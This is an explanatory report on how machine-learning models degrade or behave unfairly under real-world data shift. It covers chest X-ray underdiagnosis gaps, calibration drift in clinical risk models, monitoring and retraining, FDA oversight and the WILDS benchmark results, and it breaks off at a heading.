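If a hospital uses an X-ray model to decide whom to see first, a sick patient whom the model calls healthy may wait longer for treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured which groups this happens to most. They trained networks on public collections of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, Stanford and NIH, and on the three combined (707,626 images). For the test, they held out patients from the same sources. The collections use the label "no finding" for images without any of the listed diseases, and the researchers defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as

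P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is in the group and has a disease)

In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance mostly for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compare this with Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), an early study that also looked at combinations of groups, in commercial programs that classify gender from photographs of faces.

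Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the over-80 group was very small, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

In most of the data, the groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms, so the networks tended to classify these patients as healthy. Random mistakes would have increased both kinds of error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the networks amplify a bias in the records, because doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups.

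The gaps have persisted in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model that works with both images and text. On the Boston data, the model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Different patients or wrong labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that such gaps can have other causes, such as disease being more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40.

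A difference in disease rates would not affect the underdiagnosis rate if the network judged everyone by the same signs, as the first section explained. But *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) confirms that networks can pick up a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. Suppose an older Black woman with an ambiguous shadow on her X-ray has a 20% chance of having no disease. If disease looks the same at both ages, Bayes' rule gives a younger woman with the same shadow about a 40% chance. A model that clears every patient whose chance of having no disease is above 30% would clear the younger woman and flag the older one. Even if every predicted risk is right, across many patients this produces more false all-clears and fewer false alarms among the young, which is the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

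Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of a group's 100 sick patients as healthy. A model that copied the doctors would miss those 20 patients but still match every label, while a model that recognised all 100 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so any such errors are in both the training and the test data, and the test cannot reveal them.

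The labels are rough even where doctors made no mistakes, because software extracts them from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such software can misread negations and expressions of doubt. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which the software's labels for "no finding" had an F1 score of only 0.76. (The F1 score combines missed cases and false positives, and 1 is perfect.) *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper from Seyyed-Kalantari's team, called the labels "silver" and warned that errors in them could compound other biases.

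Developers can adjust the thresholds or give some groups more weight in training if the patients differ, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to label the images again. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the labels might be biased and that disease rates differ. They argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable anyway, because a false all-clear harms a sick patient whatever the reason for it. They are also wary of separate thresholds, which are unreliable for small groups and require the hospital to know each patient's groups.

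The disagreement is mainly about causes, since Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the networks are fair. A hospital that used one of these networks with a single threshold could expect more false all-clears in some groups, at least as judged by the existing labels. That would not necessarily mean the networks are worse at reading those patients' X-rays. AUCs within each group would be better evidence on that, but wrong labels would distort them too.

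### Household objects and voices

Labels cause a similar problem outside medicine. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. It sorted the images by household income into groups of about 2,370 and found that all six were substantially more accurate on images from richer homes.

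The incomes range from about $27 to $19,671 a month after adjustment for local prices, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), so the photographs show very different objects under the same name. One "bed" is a straw mat, and a system that correctly answered "mat" could be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* therefore adds a description of each object's function, such as "object used for sleeping". In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of the images with typical pictures of the same object and recorded the differences using a list of sixteen factors.

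Speech technology also worked less well for some groups at the start of the decade. Earlier studies had found that speech recognition served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well, and *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) describes the harm that such errors did to African American users. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested how well systems recognise who is speaking. Average accuracy was 78% for White speakers, 70% for Latino speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. The commercial service in that test, a 2021 version from Microsoft, could handle only 24 speakers at a time. These results come from products that are now several years old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

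### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Developers can often close a group gap on their own data, but the result may not hold at another hospital. Yang and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays to detect one of three conditions (fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart) or the absence of any finding. Some networks had ordinary training. For others, the researchers used one of five methods meant to make a network fairer or more robust:

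- Two methods gave more weight to groups that were small or badly served.
- Two methods trained the network against an opponent that tried to guess the patient's group from the network's internal features, so that the network learned to remove that information.
- One method averaged the network's weights over the course of training, which tends to help on new data in general.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. They grouped patients by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined, and defined the gap between groups as the difference in the share of sick patients a network missed.

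On the Boston data, ordinary training left a gap of 20 percentage points in detecting an enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several of the methods closed it with little change in AUC.

A network's AUC in Boston predicted its AUC at the other hospitals well, but the gap it showed in Boston predicted its gap elsewhere much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic studied, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. For age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, however, the correlation was 0.98.

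A gap can open at a new hospital because the move hurts one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate)

Yang and colleagues moved a network from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, it missed disease in sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The developers could not have predicted this from an internal test at Stanford, however carefully they compared the sexes.

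The researchers also tested eight rules for choosing a network using only data from the first hospital. In 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient characteristic, they compared each rule's choice with the network that had the smallest gap on the outside data. Choosing the network with the smallest gap at the first hospital was not the best rule. Networks whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group had smaller gaps elsewhere on average. Among the training methods, one of the two that remove such information did best.

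A likely reason is that a network can use age or race as a shortcut, and the link between those traits and disease differs between hospitals. The evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks from the paper's tiny p-values, because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 combinations. The researchers also set a new threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the developer's threshold could see different gaps.

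Removing demographic information does not always make a model fair. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that a model may need such information to predict well. Yang and colleagues accept that characteristics such as sex can be causes of disease. They also found that, for the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

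The size of the gap also depends on the type of image and the groups compared. In the study's 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, the gaps by age and sex were under 2 percentage points for skin images. For eye images, the gap was 3 points between women and men but 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. A hospital therefore has to measure the gaps on its own patients. When Yang and colleagues published the study in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration relied on the developer's assessment and did not require external validation.

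## How fast do models get worse over time?

A model that passes a hospital's own test this year may fail the same test in five years, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change but the model does not. These changes can build up slowly or happen within days, as when a laboratory switches to a new test kit or a pandemic begins. The model can also cause some of these changes, because doctors act on its warnings.

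The rate of decline varies. In two studies of about a decade each, models kept ranking patients about equally well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed risks. Suicide-risk models at a Boston hospital network also got worse at ranking patients. One version lost about 5% of its above-chance ranking ability in two years and 12% in eight.

### Ranking outlasts calibration

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would suddenly lose kidney function during a hospital stay. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. Every model's AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven came to overestimate the risk.

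The main reason was that the injury became rarer. Its frequency in these hospitals fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would by then have overestimated the risk by about a quarter. This is close to the pure label shift described in the first section, where the AUC stays the same and calibration gets worse.

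Among the seven models, the overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis and colleagues link this difference to changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury. In a thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis found a similar pattern in models that predict death within 30 days of admission, except that a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted no more than the random forest. Protection against overfitting may therefore limit drift as much as a more flexible type of model does.

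Drift can become large, as it did for EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery score. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Average predicted risk of death | Observed deaths | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

The predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people with a recent heart attack. But fewer patients died, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. By the end, the score overstated the risk of death almost threefold, even though its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

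However, poor calibration does not always change decisions, because a drift in predicted risk changes them only if it moves patients across the threshold at which doctors act. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The AUCs did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for some of the sepsis and delirium models, but this had no effect on net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones.

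### Eight years of suicide-risk models

Ranking ability can fade too. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied patients with a mental health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham. Their models predicted who would attempt suicide within a year, mainly from counts of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests in each patient's record. The researchers built models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and compared the older models with a fresh one on the same year's patients:

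ageing loss = (AUC of the fresh model − AUC of the old model) ÷ (AUC of the fresh model − 0.5)

Case mix cannot distort this loss much, because the test patients are the same for both models.

The researchers tried five ways of training. The simplest used only the latest year's patients, and another pooled all patients up to that year. TransGLM also uses data from earlier years that resemble the latest one. Maximin combines the yearly models to guard against the worst case among them. ADAPT is the team's own method.

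| Training method | Mean AUC when fresh | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 0.763 | not stated | over 17% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |

The pooled model's loss over eight years is about as large as the median loss of a cardiovascular model tested on outside patients, although the cardiovascular figure uses the development AUC as its baseline. Maximin's performance fell slowly mainly because it was the weakest method to begin with, so its small losses are no reason to prefer it.

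The eight-year figures are less reliable than the two-year ones. Models from 2010 to 2020 allow only three comparisons eight years apart, and all three span late 2015, when American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Part of the loss may therefore come from this sudden change. On patients from 2020, TransGLM had an AUC of 0.850 when trained for 2016 and 0.833 when trained for 2015. The difference was smaller for ADAPT, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.863.

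Xiong and colleagues also tested the Boston models on patients at Duke. TransGLM lost 5.7% there after two years, slightly less than in Boston, but 24.8% after eight. The model trained on a single year lost 11.5% in two years. These losses exclude the initial effect of moving the models to Duke, because the baseline is a fresh Boston model tested on the same Duke patients. They did not report calibration. Their data included 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, so the attempt rate was artificial.

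### The claim that 91% of models degrade

A broader test suggests that ageing is almost universal, but its headline figure is hard to interpret. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, applied four common types of model to 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then tested it after a random delay. The measure was the ratio of the later error to the error at the time of training:

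relative error = mean squared error after the delay ÷ mean squared error at training

A ratio of 1 means no change. The paper does not specify how far above 1 the ratio had to rise, or for how long, before a combination counted as degraded. The 91% could therefore include models whose error grew by anything from a few per cent to tenfold.

The 32 datasets also cover only four subjects: flight delays at 15 American airports, the next day's prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Airports and shares make up 26 of them. Models built from decision trees cannot predict a value above the highest one in their training data, so they will fail on any share that keeps rising. Xiong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years, but its only hospital data are waiting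 times.

On one weather dataset, a neural network predicted accurately for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a penalised linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. Other models kept a steady median error, but the gap between their good and bad periods widened. Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle. A weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

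Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, and that changes in the data can trigger it but not fully explain it. The two models that behaved differently on the same data show that the choice of model matters. The wider conclusion is less secure because the relation between the inputs and the quantity to be predicted could have changed, even though the researchers chose datasets in which that quantity had no abrupt changes. Wild-Time, a benchmark described in the next section, tests decay on other kinds of data.

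A small average loss can also hide rapid decay in a small group of patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) compared each year's models with those from the year before, testing both on the current year's patients. Where the researchers found a shift, the gap in AUC was much larger within certain groups of patients than in the whole population. Some of that difference is expected, because an algorithm selected the groups because they had changed.

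### Sudden breaks

A sudden change can take a long time to show. In March 2023, Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health care provider, switched to a new kit for measuring LDH, an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that the measured values moved away from the earlier ones gradually over 18 months. A monitor that looked for a jump in the week of the switch could have missed the change. The researchers simulated the impact afterwards, so the case is evidence of a risk but doesn't document harm to patients.

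Other drops in performance last only a day or two. Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions by an Epic model that estimates whether patients at Mount Sinai in New York will miss their appointments. On ordinary days, patients missed 18.8% of appointments and the AUC was 0.646. During heat waves, storms and floods, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the AUC fell by as much as 0.084, more than half of the model's margin above chance (0.5). Retraining after each storm would be pointless, because the old pattern presumably returns once the weather is back to normal.

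The Covid-19 pandemic changed hospitals' patients, diseases and work at the same time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts before and during the pandemic. Covid-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and low oxygen, which are also warning signs of sepsis, so alerts would probably become more common among hospital patients. The number of alerts measures the burden on staff but does not show whether the model became less accurate, because severe Covid-19 can itself lead to sepsis, in which case the alert is correct.

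The pandemic also affected predictions about people who were not in hospital. In the insurance claims, the outcomes with a detected shift in 2020 included acute bronchitis, acute sinusitis and abnormal breast imaging. People had fewer chances to catch ordinary infections and often postponed screening, so a change in diagnoses did not necessarily mean a change in health.

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure outside hospitals. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from search queries how many people had a flu-like illness. The estimates were close to the official figures at first but far too high in the winter of 2012–13, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. The relation between searches and illness can change because news reports about flu can prompt healthy people to search for symptoms, and changes to a search engine can alter what people type. The error was easy to spot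 because official figures followed within weeks.

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses to renovate and resell, using pricing models to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the programme, having paid more for many houses than it expected to get back. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Others have blamed the company's push to buy many houses quickly and its shortage of workers to renovate them, and nobody has cleanly separated the model's errors from the company's decisions.

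A company that uses a model to price the houses it buys can lose money even if the model is right on average. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept only the high ones, the company overpays by 5% on every house it buys. A loss on those houses is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less accurate.

### When a warning prevents what it predicted

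A medical model can appear inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. If it predicts that a patient is likely to deteriorate and a doctor prevents this, the records will show a high predicted risk and no deterioration. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem, because nobody observes what would have happened without treatment.

In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 4% of the others would have a complication. Doctors then start treating every flagged patient, which halves those patients' risk.

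| | Before doctors act on the flags | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 36 | 36 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The model has helped to prevent 20 complications, yet every measure of its performance is worse. Its predicted risk for the flagged patients is now twice the observed one. In general, for patients with the same findings,

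observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction in risk from treatment)

Retraining on the new records can then harm patients. If the data do not show who received the treatment, the new model will give the flagged patients a risk of 20%. If the hospital raises an alarm only above 30%, the alarms stop, doctors no longer give the treatment, and the 20 prevented complications return. Recalibration has the same problem because it also fits predictions to the observed frequencies. Retraining again later would return the predicted risk to 40%, and the model could keep switching between the two estimates.

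Including the treatment in the data helps only partly. Doctors usually have reasons for leaving a flagged patient untreated, so these patients' outcomes are a poor guide to what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. A randomised comparison is more reliable. At the University Hospital of Bern, intensive-care units alternate in random order between periods with and without alerts from BEACON, a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The trial compares deaths and the severity of organ failure between the two kinds of period, so a prevented failure counts as a benefit of the model.

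BEACON also shows how warnings can change a model's inputs. Noori and colleagues found that staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of a circulatory alarm in 74% of cases, compared with 60% at similar times without an alarm. The model's predictions depend on how recent these tests are. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could mistake a drop in the score caused by old data for an improvement in the patient.

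An earlier offline test found only a minor effect of this kind, but it excluded times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is greatest. The link between alarms and tests may not be causal, because a deteriorating patient could prompt both. Still, anyone who retrains BEACON on recent records will be using data that the alarms may have influenced.

### Watching the inputs while outcomes are pending

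Comparing predictions with outcomes is the obvious way to detect a decline, but outcomes arrive late. A model that predicts suicide risk over one year needs a year of follow-up. Fraud may come to light only when a customer complains, and a borrower may take months to default. Rare outcomes add further delay. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At the 2.8% death rate in the heart-surgery data, a hospital would need about 3,600 operations to record 100 deaths, which could take several years.

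Many teams therefore monitor the inputs and treat a change as a warning. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, show that this can be misleading. They used a fixed model to find tumours in microscope images from the Camelyon17 benchmark. Three of the five sites served as the reference, and the other two had different scanners. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of those two sites and measured how far the batches differed from the reference, relative to the normal variation between reference batches.

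| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on two common measures | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Shift on a third measure (Mahalanobis distance) | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

On the third measure, the shift was twice as large at the site where the model did slightly better. An alarm triggered by input shift would have gone off at both sites but been useful at only one, because these measures detect any difference between images, including differences that make a tumour easier to recognise.

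The model's confidence was a better guide. At site 4, its predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, while at site 5 those for tumours and normal tissue were further apart. Guan and Zhou used this to build an indicator that requires no diagnoses, and it tracked the loss closely. But the evidence comes from two sites of one benchmark, and the 20 batches from a site are not independent tests. Confidence would also fail as a warning if a model became confidently wrong, for example by relying on a shortcut.

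Even when a shift in the inputs matters, its cause may be unclear. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database error has replaced their activity with zeros, though their behaviour hasn't changed. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but retraining might fix the first problem, while the second requires repairing the database.

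The researchers simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without knowing who had cancelled. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which assumes the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over their outcomes, which assumes only the recording has changed.

| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Customers less active | Activity data lost for half the records | Both |
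|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when the assumption was wrong. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline directly, so engineers can reproduce them on old data with known outcomes.

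Alarms based on real outcomes can also be false. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the gap in BEACON's AUC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. They used a cumulative sum, which adds up deviations from the usual level so that a small but lasting change eventually triggers a warning. The sum briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning level of 0.225. They attributed this to the small number of patients in each period. They had also estimated the usual level from only two periods, which makes any warning level uncertain.

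### Recalibrate, retrain or wait for an alarm

Recalibration is the easiest repair, and it suits models like EuroSCORE that still rank patients by risk about as well as before. By the end of the study period, dividing every patient's predicted odds of death by about three would have made the average prediction match the observed death rate. This correction requires estimating only one number from local outcomes. It would not have helped the suicide-risk models, whose AUC had fallen.

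Retraining can restore a model's ranking of patients, but the newest data alone may be too few. In Boston, a new model trained on only the latest year had an average AUC of 0.763. The pooled model, trained on many years of data, started at 0.800, and a loss of 5.1% of its discrimination above chance brings it to about 0.785 after two years. The averages cover slightly different years, but they suggest that a two-year-old pooled model can outperform a new one trained on a single year. The drawback of older data is that they describe patients and practices that no longer exist.

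A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan but can leave a model outdated after a sudden change. If a hospital retrains each January and its laboratory changes a test in March, the model may run on altered inputs for ten months. In a year with little change, retraining brings the risks of a new model for little gain. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely only on updates every year or two. They also advise fitting the schedule to the type of model, because their regression models drifted faster than their random forest and neural network.

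Retraining when an alarm goes off avoids the fixed delay, but according to Vela and colleagues it requires a reliable trigger, a robust automatic procedure and constant access to recent outcomes. The results from pathology and the music service show how hard it is to build a reliable trigger without recent outcomes. Automatic retraining can also make a model forget patterns it learned from older data, or give different results depending on a random starting value. Many high-risk industries, including health care, have preferred to avoid it. None of these studies compared scheduled and alarm-based retraining on the same patients, so the case for alarms rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

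ADAPT tries to reduce the need for either by preparing for change in advance. It fits a separate model to each past year and then forms mixtures of these yearly models. It keeps the mixtures that still predict reasonably well on recent patients, as a set C of plausible futures. The final model β is the one with the smallest error in the worst of them:

choose β to minimise the largest value of error(β, c) over all futures c in C

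If C is very small, the method amounts to training on the latest data. If C includes every mixture, the model becomes overcautious, as Maximin did. The method needs only the old models' coefficients, so hospitals do not have to share old patient records. It lost about half as much performance as the pooled model over two years in Boston, although the researchers were testing their own method. They acknowledge that it assumes the future will be broadly similar to the past, and that it would need other safeguards against something like a new pandemic.

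### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These rules are better suited to catching broken devices than model drift, because a single case rarely reveals poor calibration. For example, if a patient with a predicted risk of 8% survives an operation, the outcome doesn't show that the prediction should have been 3%.

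Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a product. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on new data, and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application. This removes one obstacle to regular retraining but does not require developers to retrain.

Most expectations for monitoring come from guidance, which does not bind developers as a law does. Noori and colleagues write that recent FDA guidance emphasizes automated oversight and managing a product throughout its life, and they describe mandatory reporting after approval as a proposal. They argue that hospitals cannot meet such expectations without a record of each prediction and, where possible, its outcome, and medicine has no common standard for keeping such records. The FDA's device rules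 do not cover purely administrative software, such as a model that predicts missed appointments.

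## What do benchmarks of real-world shift show?

Most of the losses described so far come from individual models, each with its own patients, definitions and scoring. A benchmark is a public dataset with fixed training cases, test cases and scoring rules, so researchers can train many models on it and compare their losses directly. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) combines ten datasets whose shifts come from real differences between hospitals, cameras, countries or people. Ordinary models do worse under shift on all ten, and training methods designed to prevent this rarely help. The benchmark cannot show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which models lose performance.

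### How WILDS measures a loss

Every case in WILDS has a label for its source, such as the hospital that prepared a tissue slide or the camera that took a photograph. The researchers train a model on some sources, tune it on a few others and test it on the rest. In some datasets the same groups appear in both training and testing, and the score is the model's performance on the group where it does worst.

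A low score on new sources may only mean that their cases are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then has to find them in North America. Wheat that grows more densely is harder to pick out, so even a model trained in the new region might score below the European result. The fair baseline is therefore a model that has learned from data like the test data:

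gap = score of a model trained on test-like data − score of the imported model, both on the same test cases

The first section described comparing an imported model with a locally trained one, but few datasets have enough cases from the test sources to train a separate model. Koh and colleagues therefore usually replace part of the original training set with some of these cases, keeping its size about the same. For wheat, a model trained on the mixed set was 63.3% accurate in the new countries, compared with 49.6% for the imported model. The true gap may be larger, since the mixed model has to fit both regions and is trained on a limited number of local cases.

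The first five rows of the table use this baseline. The others use baselines that are easier to obtain.

| Task (dataset) | What is new in the test | Measure | Without shift | Under shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 82.9 | 71.0 | 11.9 |
| Wheat heads (GlobalWheat) | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Genetic treatment of cells (RxRx1) | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
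| Land use (FMoW) | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Household wealth (PovertyMap) | Country | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Animal species (iWildCam) | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Code completion (Py150) | Software project | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Properties of molecules (OGB-MolPCBA) | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
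| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Group mentioned | Accuracy in the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

For the animal and code datasets, an ordinary internal test is a reasonable baseline. The researchers randomly divided hundreds of cameras and thousands of software projects between training and testing, so neither set should be much harder than the other.

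For comments and reviews, the "without shift" figure is the average over everyone, so the gap instead measures how unevenly the model performs across groups or reviewers. Chance can produce much of such a gap. In a similar test on Yelp reviews, with 25 reviews per person, accuracy was 71.5% on average and 56.0% for the 10th-percentile reviewer. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at about 60%, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap.

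### A tumour detector at a fifth hospital

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 image patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, tuned on the fourth and tested on the fifth, whose slides looked least like the others.

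Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The 22.9-point drop between the training hospitals and the fifth exaggerates the effect of the shift, because the held-out patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, a form of data leakage.

To get a fairer baseline, the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Without the local slide, the model's margin over chance was therefore more than a third smaller. Training on more of the hospital's slides might have raised accuracy further.

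These figures are averages over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting values. At the fifth hospital, the standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points, so two runs of the same program could easily differ by ten points. The runs differed much less at the fourth hospital, and those that scored well there did not reliably score well at the fifth. A developer who validates a model at one outside hospital could therefore choose one that performs poorly at the next.

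The pathology model that Guan and Zhou tested on Camelyon17 failed at one of two new hospitals and did slightly better than usual at the other. Another model may do poorly at different hospitals. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that identified stain as the main source of variation in these images.

### Satellite images of Africa after 2015

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model assigns satellite images to 62 kinds of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained models on images from before 2013 and tested them on new locations. Average accuracy was 59.7% on images from the same early years and 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards. The drop seems modest for such a gap in time, but the results varied widely by region.

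| Accuracy | Before 2013 | 2016 onwards | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |

On the early images, Africa had the second-highest accuracy of the five regions, so a developer who checked every region before release would have seen no problem there. On the later images, the model misclassified two in three African locations. An aid agency using it to map African settlements would have learned little about its accuracy there from the global average of 53%.

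Some of this fall would have happened without any shift. The original model's worst-region accuracy fell by 26 points, from about 58% on the early images to 32% on the later ones. When the researchers replaced half of the training images with ones from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy was 56.9% on the early images and 48.6% on the later ones. By this measure, shift explains about 16 of the 26 points, and the rest may reflect harder images.

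A shortage of training images from Africa cannot fully explain the performance loss there, since Oceania also had few images and performance fell much less. Koh and colleagues suspect that the mix of land uses matters, because the African images contain far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from elsewhere. They found no sharp drop in performance when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014.

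PovertyMap also shows how an average can hide a loss. In this benchmark, models estimate the wealth of African villages and towns from satellite images. In countries absent from the training data, the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.78, slightly below the 0.83 of a model trained on images from all countries. Among rural places alone, the correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.60 for the model trained on all countries. Towns are generally richer than villages, so a model can keep a high overall correlation by telling the two apart, even if it has become bad at ranking villages, which a programme for the rural poor would need it to do.

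### Later years

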